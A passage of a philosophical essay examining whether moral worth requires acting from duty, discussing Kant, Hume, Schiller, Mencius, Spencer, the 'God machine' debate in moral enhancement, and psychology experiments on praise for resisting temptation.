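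Satne thinks that the critics treat motives as forces that push people into acting, whereas Kant held that a desire moves a free agent only if she makes it part of her maxim, and so treats it as a reason. She therefore interprets Kant's argument as being about the agent's reasons rather than about whether duty is more reliable. An act is accidentally right, in the sense that matters to Kant, if its being right was not the agent's reason for doing it. On this interpretation, someone who helped her neighbours every day for fifty years out of sympathy would still have done the right thing by accident each time.

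Satne proposes two maxims on which the philanthropist might act. The first is to help people in need whenever he feels inclined to. She thinks this is impermissible because he gives no thought to whether his help is morally appropriate, and as far as she can see, nobody could will such a maxim as a universal law. The second is to help whenever he feels inclined to, as long as he sincerely believes that helping is not wrong. She considers this permissible, but thinks his help still lacks moral worth because he would not give it if he didn't feel like it.

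Neither maxim fits the rescuer at the canal very well. She is not consulting her inclinations, and her principle, if she has one, is more like "when a child is drowning, get the child out". Her sympathy explains why she cares about the child, but she does not make it a condition of helping. Satne could answer that this maxim does not describe the rescue as a duty either, so its rightness is still not her reason for acting. That is true, but Kant's opponents do not think it has to be. If duty were more reliable, that would be an independent reason to prefer it. Satne's interpretation avoids that doubtful claim, but opponents can still reply that her acting rightly is no accident, because the danger that makes the rescue right is also what moves her. Present-day accounts of accidental rightness develop this reply.

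Her reading of Kant fits the philanthropist better than the preface, where Kant does seem to be talking about how often other motives lead people to do wrong. Satne distinguishes whether an act is right, whether it has moral worth and whether the agent is virtuous, and she thinks only virtue requires a reliable motive. In his later work, Kant claimed that human beings are by nature committed to morality only as long as it doesn't require them to give up too much of their own happiness. Satne argues that even someone like this can act from duty on a particular occasion, and that the act then has moral worth, even though it gives little assurance that they will do the same next time. Henry Allison, another Kant scholar, disagrees. He thinks an act can have moral worth only if the agent would still have done it in different circumstances, because otherwise she was merely lucky.

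### What acting from duty does not demand

Kant had just remarked that it is hard to tell whether people act from duty when they also want to do the same thing, and he chose the example of the philanthropist to separate the two motives. Grief removes the philanthropist's sympathy so that the reader can see whether anything else will move him, much as Lorenz replaced the captive jackdaw with a cloth. The example shows that duty can move him without sympathy, but it doesn't show that duty is absent whenever sympathy is present. Many readers have nevertheless thought that Kant wanted people to do their duty without enjoying it, because the philanthropist's help gains moral worth only when he has stopped caring. The poet Friedrich Schiller made fun of this idea.

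Kant thought that people could act from duty without any philosophy. A man who needs to borrow money may wonder whether to promise to repay it when he knows he can't. Kant thought the man need only ask whether he could accept everyone doing the same. If they did, nobody would believe such promises, so there would be no point in making one. Kant believed that ordinary people already reason like this, though not in such abstract terms.

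For Kant, people do not have to be certain of their motives. He wrote in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* that nobody can see far enough into his own heart to be sure that his purpose was pure in even a single action. McCarty argues in *Duty and Moral Worth* that Kant expected people to aim at doing their duty rather than at moral worth.

### When duty and sympathy are both present

Most people who help a friend both like the friend and think they ought to help. In 1979, the philosopher Richard Henson proposed two models for deciding whether such acts have moral worth, named after military documents. A battle citation honours a soldier for a particular victory. On this model, an act has moral worth only if the sense of duty prevailed without help from any inclination, as it did in the grieving philanthropist. A fitness report states whether a soldier is ready for service. On this model,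 an act has moral worth if the person's sense of duty was present and would have been enough to make her act, even if she also wanted to. Suppose a woman drives her neighbour to hospital because she is fond of him and also thinks she ought to. Her act has no moral worth on the battle-citation model, but it does on the fitness-report model if she would have driven him even without the fondness.

The fitness-report model seems more humane, but it is hard to say what "enough" means. McCarty points out that if the agent's sense of duty was enough to make her act, it is unclear why it was not the motive from which she acted. It is also unclear how much temptation a sense of duty must be able to overcome. A shopkeeper's conscience might keep him honest only as long as honesty costs him nothing. If that is enough, his honesty still depends on the market. But hardly any acts will have moral worth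 if his conscience has to be strong enough to overcome every temptation.

In her 1981 reply to Henson, Herman argued that an act has moral worth if the person did it because she was concerned to do what is right. Whether that motive would have prevailed in other circumstances depends on the strength of her character, and the act can have moral worth even if she would fail to act rightly on another day.

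Herman also described how duty can operate alongside other motives. It often works as a limiting condition, in that a person does what she wants only if she judges it to be morally acceptable. Someone who has lunch with a friend does so out of friendship, but her sense of duty would lead her to cancel if she remembered promising to be somewhere else. Herman thought that this limiting role is not enough to give a required act moral worth. The person must act from the motive of duty, though she may also have other reasons to be glad of what she is doing.

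McCarty describes a more generous proposal, that an act prompted by kindness can have moral worth if duty supervises the kindness. The sympathetic rescuer's act of jumping in out of pity might then have moral worth, as long as she would not have held another swimmer under to reach the child sooner. McCarty rejects this because he thinks motives prompt people to act and cannot supervise one another. He also reports Paul Benson's objection that if it is good for feelings to prompt moral acts, it should be good for them to supervise those acts too. This objection seems strong in the rescuer's case, since pity for the other swimmer might restrain her as well as duty would. Satne would also reject the proposal, because she thinks her philanthropist's help has no moral worth even though his second maxim includes this kind of limit.

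### Is there a duty to act from duty?

If people had a duty to act from duty, the sympathetic rescuer would have done something wrong, or at least left part of her duty undone. Walschots (2022), in *Kant and the Duty to Act from Duty*, argues that Kant recognised no such duty. The British philosopher W. D. Ross had earlier assumed that Kant did, and objected that the idea contradicts itself. Suppose my duty is to help you from the thought that helping you is my duty. Then I must think that my duty is simply to help, but according to the theory my duty is to help from a certain motive. Adding the motive to the thought doesn't remove the problem, because the new thought still ends with a duty simply to help, and so would any further revision. Allison saw a different regress, in which the duty to act from duty would itself have to be fulfilled from duty, and so on without end.

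Walschots thinks there is a simpler problem, which is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and people cannot produce a motive in themselves at will. Ross made the same point, and in a later book he no longer attributed the mistaken view to Kant. Kant did call doing one's duty from duty the greatest moral perfection. But he wrote that the law commands people only to strive to make the thought of duty a sufficient motive, not to succeed on any given occasion.

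Kant gave several reasons in the passages Walschots relies on. He said that there is no duty to love, because he could not love just by willing to. Respect for the law is, for him, the feeling that moves someone who acts from duty. He argued that people can recognise a duty only if they already have this respect, so a duty to have it would amount to a duty to have duties. He also said that the law commands only striving because people cannot be certain of their own motives. None of these reasons supports a duty to act from duty, but only in the remark about love did he clearly say that people can't choose what moves them.

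Walschots's conclusion is in tension with Satne's account, in which a free agent decides whether to act on sympathy or on duty. Walschots accepts that everyone always has the moral motive, but denies that anyone can make it effective at a moment's notice. If he is right, whether a given rescue has moral worth is partly outside the rescuer's control. Either way, a person who helps out of sympathy has done everything that duty required.

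### Feelings that nature supplies

Kant also gave natural feeling a larger part in his later ethics. He listed four capacities that make people responsive to duty: moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself. He thought nobody could have a duty to acquire them, because a person without them could not be under any duty. Schoenecker, in *Kant ueber Menschenliebe als moralische Gemuetsanlage* ("Kant on Love of Humanity as a Moral Predisposition"), interprets them as necessary both for being aware of the moral law and for being moved by it. Moral feeling is pleasure at the thought that one's act agrees with duty, or displeasure at the thought that it conflicts with duty. Kant believed that everyone has this feeling by nature, and that someone entirely without it would be "morally dead" and no different from an animal.

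The sense of duty therefore depends on moral feeling, which people do not choose or learn but can strengthen. Kant described this feeling as a response to the thought of duty, so it is not an innate adjustment like a jackdaw's attack, which needs only a dangling black object to trigger it.

Kant also thought sympathy was useful. *Rational Beings with Emotional Needs* (Paytas, 2015) highlights his claim that nature has made people receptive to one another's joy and pain, and that they have a duty to use these feelings to promote active and rational benevolence. He therefore thought people should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or places where the poor live merely to spare themselves painful feelings. He even conceded that nature gave people such feelings to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish.

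Scholars disagree about how far this duty extends. On the usual interpretation, sympathy is valuable only as a means of getting people to help. Schoenecker, in *Sympathie als praktische Teilnehmung* ("Sympathy as Practical Participation"), objects that Kant also described active participation in what happens to others as a duty in its own right. On either interpretation, someone might visit a debtors' prison because he thinks he ought not to let his sympathy fade, and then pay a prisoner's debt out of pity. Kant's account clearly gives the visit moral worth. The payment is harder to judge because, although pity moved him to make it, he had gone there out of duty to keep that pity alive.

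## Would a being that is good by nature lack anything?

Kant recommended visiting debtors' prisons to keep pity alive, because human feelings come and go. A person whose feelings were always good would not need such visits, and Kant's advice leaves open what to think of that person. Suppose another passer-by, Anna, reaches the canal. She has no wish to stay dry while a child is drowning, and it never occurs to her to walk on. Many people would admire the dutiful rescuer for overcoming his reluctance, but Anna has no reluctance to overcome, and that may make her the better person.

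Aristotle's view of temperance suggests that a person can be virtuous without having to resist temptation. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguished a temperate person from one who is merely self-controlled. Suppose two dinner guests each leave the last slice of cake for a latecomer. The self-controlled guest longs to eat it but holds back because he knows he shouldn't. The temperate guest is content to leave it. Aristotle thought that reason guides both guests, but only the temperate guest's desires agree with it. He called self-control a mixed condition rather than a virtue.

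He also remarked that a good thing is better when it is harder, which seems to favour the self-controlled guest. The philosopher Philippa Foot suggested a way to reconcile these claims in her essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978). Difficulty adds to a person's credit when it comes from his circumstances, but a difficulty that comes from a fault in his character counts against him. Poverty makes it harder for a man to return a purse he has found, so he shows more honesty by returning it. But if he feels tempted to steal it, the temptation shows that he is not completely honest.

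Aristotle would not have considered Anna fully virtuous if she had merely been born kind. He accepted that people can be brave or just by nature, and that children and animals have such dispositions too. But he warned that these natural virtues are harmful without understanding, just as a strong man who cannot see falls all the more heavily. A naturally fearless boy who can't swim might jump into the canal to save someone and need rescuing himself. Aristotle held that natural courage becomes true virtue only when the person also has practical wisdom, the ability to work out what a situation calls for. His temperate guest therefore has a small appetite and also understands why he should leave the cake.

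### Mencius and Xunzi on effort

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, had more confidence in what people are born with. He argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they wanted to please the child's parents, wanted praise or disliked the sound of its cries. The suddenness makes calculation unlikely, but it does not rule out a dislike of the cries. Experimenters have found that kind of explanation hard to exclude in rats.

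Mencius called this compassion the sprout of benevolence. He thought that people also have natural feelings of shame, deference, and approval and disapproval, which can grow into righteousness, propriety and wisdom. Like sprouts, these feelings need care. A king once spared a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice and ordered a sheep to take its place. Mencius told him that he had pitied the ox because he had seen it and had not seen the sheep. The king was capable of compassion, but he had not extended it to his own people.

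According to Mencius, the legendary king Shun acted out of benevolence and righteousness and did not set out to practise them. He was like a host who thinks about whether his guests are warm enough, rather than about being a good host. Mencius also said that Shun was good by nature, while some later kings had to work to become good. But Shun did not act blindly, since Mencius praised his clear understanding of the world and of human relationships.

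Xunzi, a Confucian of the following century, argued that human nature is bad and that goodness comes from deliberate effort. He thought people are born with a love of profit and a tendency to envy, and will fight if they simply follow these feelings. A hungry man who lets his elders eat first is, on this view, acting against his natural desires. Xunzi compared people to warped wood, which becomes straight only after a carpenter steams it and forces it into shape. He held that the sages had the same nature as everyone else. They made standards of conduct as a potter makes pots, so the standards were no more part of their nature than pots are part of a potter's.

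Xunzi and Mencius disagreed partly about the meaning of "nature". For Xunzi, it meant what people have without learning or working at it. Mencius was thinking more of what they grow into under good conditions, as barley does in decent soil. They differed less about what a fully good person is like. Xunzi considered effort essential to becoming good, but he wrote that a sage can follow his desires and still act in an orderly way, without forcing himself.

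Anna could therefore be like Shun, or she could have spent twenty years learning not to think of herself first. If she trained herself, people can also admire her for that, since she is partly responsible for her character. But her training does not change what she notices at the canal or why she jumps in. Someone who credits only the trained Anna for the rescue is crediting her for training she did long before it.

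### A will that has no use for "ought"

Kant agreed that the best possible will would do right without a struggle. In the *Groundwork*, he wrote that a holy (perfectly good) will, such as God's, would be subject to the same moral laws as a human will, but that they would not be commands for it. Parents tell a child that she ought to share her sweets because she might keep them all. A holy will cannot depart from the moral law, so telling it what it ought to do would be pointless.

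Kant ranked a holy will above any human will even though a holy will does not act from duty, so he did not believe that all goodness requires a sense of duty. The argument that only acts from duty have moral worth depends on the premise that people act either from inclination or from duty. That premise is about human beings and does not apply to a holy will, which acts from neither.

Kant did not think people could reach this condition. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he argued that people depend on things outside themselves for their contentment, so they will always have desires that might conflict with the moral law. The best they can achieve is virtue, which he described as a moral disposition in a struggle. He granted that helping people out of love and sympathy is very fine, but he criticised those who imagine themselves to be volunteers, too noble to need commands. He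 interpreted the commandment to love one's neighbour as an ideal to strive for, because nobody can do something gladly on command, and anyone who already did it gladly would not need the command.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone is like Anna in every respect, but it gives us little reason to doubt that she can be like that at the canal. She may have no desire that competes with saving the child, even if she has to struggle with herself to pay her taxes.

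Some animals might seem closer to holiness than she is. Lorenz trusted his tame ravens enough to let them draw his eyelashes through their beaks. When friends warned him that a raven was a wild animal, he answered that he considered the friends more dangerous. He thought there was a very small chance that one of them was hiding a delusion of persecution and might attack him, and an astronomically smaller chance that a healthy raven's inhibition would suddenly fail. Telling such a bird that it ought to spare his eyes would be as pointless as commanding a holy will.

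A holy will and Lorenz's raven have no use for commands, but for different reasons. Kant wrote that only the thought of what is good can move a holy will. It does right because it understands what is right, and it has no desires that oppose this understanding. Nothing in Lorenz's account suggests that a raven understands why eyes matter. Suppose someone had a splinter in his eye and only the raven could pull it out. A holy being in the raven's place would remove the splinter, because the reason for sparing eyes would now be a reason for touching one. The raven would still respond to whatever normally controls its inhibition. Aristotle drew a similar contrast when he wrote that neither a beast nor a god has virtue or vice, and that a god's condition is higher than virtue while a beast's is of a different kind.

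Anna is harder to classify. She understands that the child is in danger and how to help, which is more than the raven understands about eyes, but she may not be thinking of any moral law. Kant would conclude that she is not acting as a holy will would. His opponents can reply that the child's danger is what makes the rescue good, so someone who responds to that danger already grasps what matters.

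### Schiller's ideal of a beautiful soul

Friedrich Schiller thought that Kant had made duty too grim. In a pair of Schiller's epigrams from 1797, a man who gladly helps his friends often worries that he is not virtuous, because he does it from inclination. He is advised to try to despise them and then do with disgust what duty commands. The joke is unfair, since Kant never held that people must dislike doing their duty.

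Schiller had made a more serious criticism in *On Grace and Dignity* (1793). He accepted Kant's view that feeling cannot settle what is right, but he thought people should aim at having a moral character, not just at performing individual moral acts. His ideal was the "beautiful soul", a person whose feelings have come to agree so fully with duty that they can safely guide her. She does even painful duties so easily that they look instinctive.

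Schiller also proposed a way to distinguish a beautiful soul from someone who merely has a good heart. Suppose Anna learns that her brother pushed the child into the canal, and the police ask her what she saw. If she was merely born kind, her love for her brother may make her lie. A beautiful soul would feel the same love but tell the truth, because reason would take over when feeling could no longer guide her. Schiller's ideal person therefore differs from the naturally kind person in having a sense of duty to fall back on, though she rarely needs it and the two would look the same on an ordinary day.

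Kant replied to Schiller in a footnote to the second edition of *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1794). He praised Schiller's essay and said that they agreed on the most important principles, but that he could not associate grace with duty itself, because duty involves unconditional constraint. He still thought that a virtuous person should have a cheerful temperament. In his view, someone who did his duty in a dejected and slavish spirit must secretly hate the moral law, and a joyful heart is a sign of genuine virtue.

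Kant's reply to Schiller leaves little disagreement between them. Both thought that it is better to do one's duty gladly, but that the gladness does not make the act right. Schiller considered gladness part of a complete moral character, whereas Kant treated it as evidence that the character is sound. Kant would therefore have had some doubts about the character of someone who dutifully rescued people but kept resenting it.

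### Spencer's prediction

Schiller described an ideal for individuals, but the English philosopher Herbert Spencer predicted that the whole human race would eventually do right without feeling obliged to. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he argued that people first held back from harming one another because they feared revenge, then because they feared their rulers, the ghosts of dead chiefs and the bad opinion of their neighbours. They came to associate giving up an immediate pleasure with outside compulsion, and Spencer believed that this association produced the feeling of obligation.

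He distinguished these fears from truly moral motives, which concern the natural effects of an act. In Spencer's view, a man who refrains from murder because he might hang is not yet acting morally. A moral man thinks of the victim's agony and lost happiness, and of the suffering of the victim's family. Similarly, someone who helps another from moral feeling pictures only the improvement he hopes to bring about. This nearly describes the sympathetic rescuer, except that Spencer also expected moral feelings to take account of distant and general effects.

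If the sense of obligation is a leftover from fear, people can lose it and still behave well. Spencer concluded that the sense of duty "is transitory" and will diminish as people adapt to social life. He thought a few had already reached this stage. A truly honest man, in his account, pays what he owes without any thought of compulsion, even from himself, and is impatient if something prevents him from paying. Spencer believed that moral feelings would eventually guide everyone as naturally as hunger now leads people to eat.

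His explanation relied partly on the discarded idea that people inherit the effects of their ancestors' experiences. Habit and education might still make honesty feel natural in each new generation. But the prediction also assumes that a society can remain stable enough for people's feelings to fit it. Lorenz's doves were well adapted until someone caged them. People who had lost the ability to ask what they ought to do would be similarly unprepared if a new way of harming one another appeared.

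Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, objected to using Spencer's perfect society as a guide. He argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that even if such a society does come about, it is a long way off, and the best route to it may at first lead away from it. A father might agree that his children's descendants will be honest without any sense of duty, and still have good reason to teach his children that they ought not to lie. Sidgwick's objection does not refute Spencer's prediction, but it does show that the prediction is not enough to justify giving up duty now.

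The American philosopher William James disliked the future society that Spencer described. In "The Dilemma of Determinism" (1884), he called it a "ladylike tea-table elysium" and compared it to a Sunday-school heaven with harps. He thought that a life without struggle would bore people. It might, but that is an objection to living among people like Anna, not to her character, and it would be odd to want some people to be tempted to murder so that everyone else could have a more interesting life.

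### Huxley's clock

Spencer's descendants would not have chosen to be the way they are, but the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley said he would choose something similar if he could. In an address to young Christians, *On Descartes' "Discourse Touching the Method of Using One's Reason Rightly and of Seeking Scientific Truth"* (1870), he imagined a great power offering to make him always think truly and act rightly, on condition that he become a kind of clock, wound each morning before he got up. He said he would accept immediately. "The only freedom I care about is the freedom to do right," he said, and anyone who wanted his freedom to do wrong could have it.

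Huxley was discussing the materialists' claim that a human being is nothing but a machine. He saw no particular harm in it as long as they admitted that the machine can adjust itself within certain limits. His willingness to be turned into a clock that always thinks what is true and does what is right shows that he cared more about what he did than about having alternatives. But the offer doesn't specify whether the clock's thoughts would cause its actions. If the clock helps a child because it rightly thinks the child needs help, it is not so far from Kant's holy will. If its thoughts and movements run side by side without affecting each other, it could pull a child out of a canal while thinking true thoughts about geometry. Huxley would then be doing right by the ordinary outward standard, but not for any reason of his own.

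Huxley's willingness to become a clock also does not settle whether anyone may do this to other people. He accepted the offer for himself, because he wished to do right. If a neighbour made the bargain on someone else's behalf, that person could reasonably complain about being turned into a clock, however well he behaved afterwards.

### The God machine

More recent philosophers have asked what people would lose if a machine took away only their ability to do great wrong. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) explain that it acts only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a crime like murder, torture or rape. Within nanoseconds, it makes that person change his mind or forget the idea without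 his noticing. It leaves petty thieves alone because Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only if it prevents something worse.

Both philosophers have argued that people should look for biomedical ways to strengthen moral motives such as sympathy. The bioethicist John Harris had already objected that goodness requires the freedom to be bad. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) quoted John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris wrote that "There is no virtue in doing what you must" and argued that someone who is unable to fall cannot choose good.

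Persson and Savulescu reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that making people kinder does not make them less free, whichever theory of free will is correct. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine what they do, enhancement would only change those causes, so that people did what they thought good more often, as a morally perfect person already does. If people are free only because nothing fully determines what they do, that freedom would prevent any enhancement from being completely effective.

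The God machine is different because it overrides decisions. To defend it, Persson and Savulescu use an example adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. You weigh up the reasons and decide to do the right thing, unaware that a mechanism in your brain would have forced you to make this decision if you had been about to make a wrong one. You could not have decided wrongly, but the mechanism did nothing. Persson and Savulescu think you deserve as much praise as anyone else who decided for the same reasons.

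Harris compared this to being in a locked room without knowing that the door is locked. You may want to stay, but you are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu answered that you still stay freely, because the lock did not influence your decision. In *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016), he replied with examples in which people lose a freedom they never try to use. In one, someone has secretly cancelled your passport, but you never travel. In another, seriously ill people keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case life becomes unbearable, and the machine replaces the pills with sugar. Harris thought it absurd to say that they have lost nothing as long as they never reach for the pills.

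He seems right about that, and Persson and Savulescu seem right about the praise. Someone with a cancelled passport has lost the option of travelling, but if she stays at home to look after her sick mother, she deserves no less credit. The passport and pill examples show that options can be valuable even when people don't use them, but not that an act earns credit only if the agent could have done something worse. If that were true, a father incapable of hitting his crying baby would deserve less credit for being patient with it.

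When the machine has to act, it does affect how much credit a person deserves. A man who is about to commit murder but loses interest because a computer has altered his thoughts has done nothing admirable, and he may still hate his intended victim. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* makes the related point that an intervention which only blocks people's actions can leave their immoral motives unchanged. Persson and Savulescu's machine would prevent all murders but leave some people murderous, and they accept that a mechanism of this kind would not be a moral enhancement, since it does not make anyone more strongly motivated to do right.

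Persson and Savulescu support the machine mainly for the sake of the victims. They quote Dostoevsky's character Ivan Karamazov, who describes a couple's cruelty to their little daughter and asks why people should have to know good and evil when that knowledge requires so much suffering. Harris had compared life under the machine to slavery. Persson and Savulescu think the laws of a decent state are a closer comparison, although they admit that people can break laws but could not defy the machine. Harris also doubted that anyone could trust it. He argued that a machine clever enough to do the job would have to think for itself, and that it might decide that sight leads people into temptation and arrange for all future children to be blind.

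Rob Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, draws on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination, which holds roughly that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power over them, even if he never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Sparrow argues that the God machine could make people unfree in this way even though it would act only against those who chose to do wrong. This objection explains much of what is disturbing about the machine, but it does not apply to Anna, because being born kind does not by itself give anyone power over her. If she says she could not possibly have left the child, she is describing how much she cares about it, and no one stood ready to force her into the water.

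The claim "There is no virtue in doing what you must" is therefore plausible when the "must" comes from a machine or a threat, but much less so when it comes from the person's own concern. Harris's later account of goodness, in *Moral Blindness*, is more helpful. He wrote that being good involves choosing for a reason, so it is more than happening to do no evil. The would-be murderer fails this test, but a being that is good by nature can pass it by acting on reasons, even if it never feels drawn towards doing wrong.

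### Do people admire the struggle?

Psychologists have tested whether people give more credit to someone who has to overcome temptation. Starmans and Bloom (2016), in *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak*, found that the answer depended on age. In their first experiment (described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*), 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults heard about two characters who had promised to tidy up. Both kept the promise, but one found it hard because she wanted to break it. Participants gave one character a prize for doing something good. Among the children, 78 percent chose the character who felt no conflict, while 69 percent of the adults chose the one who did. Later experiments, which included children up to the age of eight and stories about helping a sibling or lying to a parent,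 produced the same difference.

Young children do see some merit in effort. Zhao and Kushnir, in *When it's not easy to do the right thing*, tested 192 children aged from four to nine with altered versions of these stories. The children understood the merit of doing right when it required a sacrifice before they understood the merit of settling an inner conflict. *She Helped Even Though She Wanted to Play* reports that most eight- and nine-year-olds judged as adults did when the story did not state that the character had two opposing desires at once. The youngest children may think less of a girl simply because they hear that she wanted to break her promise.

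The result for adults is less secure. *Most people do not "value the struggle"* (McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues, 2024) describes two women who each find a wallet full of cash. Gabriella wants to steal the money but decides to return it, while Katy returns it without feeling any temptation. The researchers had asked other people to invent situations in which overcoming temptation would seem more virtuous than never feeling it, and they based ten stories on the answers. Even so, 72 percent of participants favoured the untempted characters when they had to choose who was "more good", and 75 percent did so on a scale that allowed a tie. In a second study with 225 participants, the figures were 78 percent when the temptation threatened strangers and 81 percent when it threatened friends or relatives.

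These results may conflict because Starmans and Bloom gave their untempted characters an extra trait. Emma, who happily tidies up her toys, doesn't like playing outside. She gives up nothing by keeping her promise, so adults may have favoured the other child for making a sacrifice. *Temptation and Virtue* (2025), a working paper, tested this explanation with 328 adults. When the untempted character disliked the alternative, 63 percent of participants gave more praise to the tempted one on average. When the story didn't mention a dislike, this fell to 53 percent. Emma's dislike of playing outside therefore seems to explain only part of the original result.

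The type of temptation may explain more. Earlier work by Berman and Small suggested that people admire willpower when the temptation is harmless, such as eating pizza instead of going to the gym, but prefer purity when it is immoral. The experiments in *Temptation and Virtue* produced both patterns, though the preference for purity was more robust. The 328 adults who gave more praise, on average, to tempted characters were judging harmless temptations, such as watching football instead of working. In the last experiment, 310 adults gave more praise to untempted characters when the temptation would have hurt someone. When it threatened only a character's own goals, there was no significant difference in praise overall, and a direct comparison slightly favoured the untempted character. Both patterns make sense on Foot's account. Resisting the desire to watch television takes effort, but the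 desire is not a fault, whereas wanting to steal from a stranger is.

What someone did also affected moral ratings much more than whether she felt tempted. In another of the paper's experiments, 94 percent of 141 adults gave higher moral ratings to conflicted characters who did the right thing than to those who did not. People who disagree about Gabriella and Katy would probably agree that both are better than someone who keeps the wallet.

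McManus and colleagues associate Kant with the view that people deserve credit for working hard to do right. That fits the grieving philanthropist, but Kant thought the best will would feel no temptation. We also learn little from the experiments about whether goodness requires a sense of duty, because a person's struggle doesn't reveal her motive. Gabriella might resist the cash because she pities its owner, and Katy might return it because she thinks she ought to. Readers are told that Katy doesn't want to steal, but not why. She could be as wise as Shun, or too rich to care about the cash.

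## Could the sense of duty itself grow out of innate dispositions?

Katy might return a stranger's wallet because she pities the owner, or because she thinks she ought to. The second motive may have grown out of the first. A child who gives back a toy because her friend is crying may later come to believe that taking it was wrong, and the human species may have acquired a conscience in a similar way. Darwin made the best-known case for this view. Before him, British philosophers had argued about whether natural kindness is a virtue.

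### Natural kindness and virtue

The third Earl of Shaftesbury distinguished goodness from virtue in *An Inquiry Concerning Virtue, or Merit* (1699). He considered a creature good if its own affections lead it to do what benefits its kind. An animal that feeds its young because it is fond of them is good, but he did not consider a tiger gentle when only a strong chain kept it from doing harm. To be virtuous, a creature must also reflect on its affections and approve or disapprove of them. A dog may love her puppies as much as a woman loves her baby, but the woman can also judge that her love is good and dislike herself when she is harsh. Shaftesbury thought animals could not do this, so he would not call even the best-natured animal virtuous.

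This is an early form of the reflection condition, the claim that only a being able to examine its own motives can act morally. Shaftesbury thought that reflection gives people a further affection, a liking for kindness itself, which comes as naturally to them as kindness does. His virtuous person therefore has everything the good animal has, plus another natural affection.

Richard Price, a Welsh minister and philosopher, was stricter. In *Moral goodness, esteem, and acting from duty*, Lemos (1991) quotes his remark that we do not call actions virtuous if they flow "merely from instinctive desires", or from anything except a regard to virtue. Lemos defends a version of this view and finds similar ideas in Joseph Butler and Thomas Reid, so it was not unique to Kant. Price believed that the understanding perceives right and wrong much as it perceives mathematical truths. An instinct might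 lead someone to the same acts, but it could not become that perception.

Price applied this to parents, holding that a mother's rescue of her child has less moral value the more it owes to instinct and the less to seeing that it is right. Suppose two mothers run into a burning house for their children, and both see that they ought to. By this measure, the mother moved more by love seems to deserve less credit. Price might reply that love doesn't reduce the rescue's value if her sense of what is right would have been enough without it, but then he would no longer be judging the rescue by how much it owes to instinct.

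### Hume's circle

Hume, in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), had already argued that virtue cannot begin with a regard for virtue. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. When we praise an act, we are really praising the motive behind it, and the act is only a sign of that motive.
2. So an act is virtuous only because of a virtuous motive.
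3. Suppose that the first motive to make an act virtuous were regard for the act's virtue.
4. Nobody can have regard for an act's virtue unless the act is already virtuous.
5. By step 2, it can already be virtuous only because of some virtuous motive.
6. So there must be a virtuous motive that comes before regard for virtue and differs from it.

Suppose someone asks why it is good to visit a sick friend and is told that a good person would want to. If he asks why she would want to and is told that visiting is good, he still doesn't know what is good about it. He would learn something about that if he were told that she cares about her friend. Hume's own example was a father who neglects his child. People blame him because his neglect shows a lack of natural affection. Hume thought that if affection were not a duty, caring for children could not be one either, and no parent could have that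 duty in mind.

Hume claimed that no act can be virtuous unless human nature contains some motive for it besides a sense of its morality, but he allowed that a particular person may act from duty alone. For example, a man who feels no gratitude may hate himself for this and do what a grateful person would do, hoping to acquire the feeling by practice or at least to hide from himself that he lacks it. Hume explained that acts are signs of motives, but people get used to looking at the acts and partly forget the motives.

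This man resembles Kant's grieving philanthropist. Kant gave the philanthropist credit for helping without sympathy, whereas Hume would have said that he was making up for the sympathy he lacked. On Hume's view, duty can substitute for a natural motive only because most people have that motive and approve of it.

### The Kantian reply

A follower of Kant can reject step 2 because it confuses whether an act is right with whether the agent deserves credit for it. Kant tests a false promise by asking whether the borrower could accept everyone making one. The answer doesn't depend on why anybody keeps promises, so duty has content of its own. A borrower who tells the lender the truth out of duty is rejecting a principle that he could not accept for everyone, so he has something more definite in mind than doing whatever a virtuous person would do.

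This reply avoids the circularity. If something other than a motive can make an act right, people can notice that the act is right and do it for that reason. The father's case is consistent with this. He ought to feed and comfort his child because the child needs it, whether or not he feels any affection.

Hume's argument still has some force. A father who fed and comforted his child with no feeling would have done those duties, but most people would think that the child was missing something. Kant's argument for a duty to help also presupposes that people care about something besides duty. He argued that nobody could will a world in which people never helped one another, because everyone sometimes needs help, but beings who wanted nothing would have no such reason to reject that world. However, people could care only about their own needs, whereas Hume wanted to show that they must already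 have a virtuous motive.

### The secret loan

The circle interested Hume mainly because it raised a problem about justice. Suppose a lender asks for his money back. A civilised person will say that honesty is reason enough to repay it. But if Hume's argument is correct, there must be another motive behind honesty, and he could not find a natural one. Self-interest often recommends keeping the money. Most people do not think about the public interest when they pay their debts, and if the loan was secret, the public has nothing at stake. Kindness to the lender may give the borrower no motive to repay if the lender is his enemy, or a miser who will never use the money, but he still owes it.

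Hume concluded that the sense of justice comes from education and human conventions. Later in the *Treatise*, he explained that people establish rules of property because they find that everyone does better when possessions are secure, and then, through sympathy with those who benefit, come to approve of keeping the rules. He still thought justice was natural in one sense, because "Mankind is an inventive species" and it is natural for them to invent something so obviously necessary.

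Hume also drew a more doubtful conclusion, that "Our sense of duty always follows the common and natural course of our passions". People usually love their children more than their nephews, and their nephews more than strangers, and he thought their duties follow the same order. This seems about right for families, but not for the loan, since the borrower must repay a man he has good reason to hate. If duty grows out of natural feelings, it must become able to oppose them.

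### Darwin and the remorseful swallow

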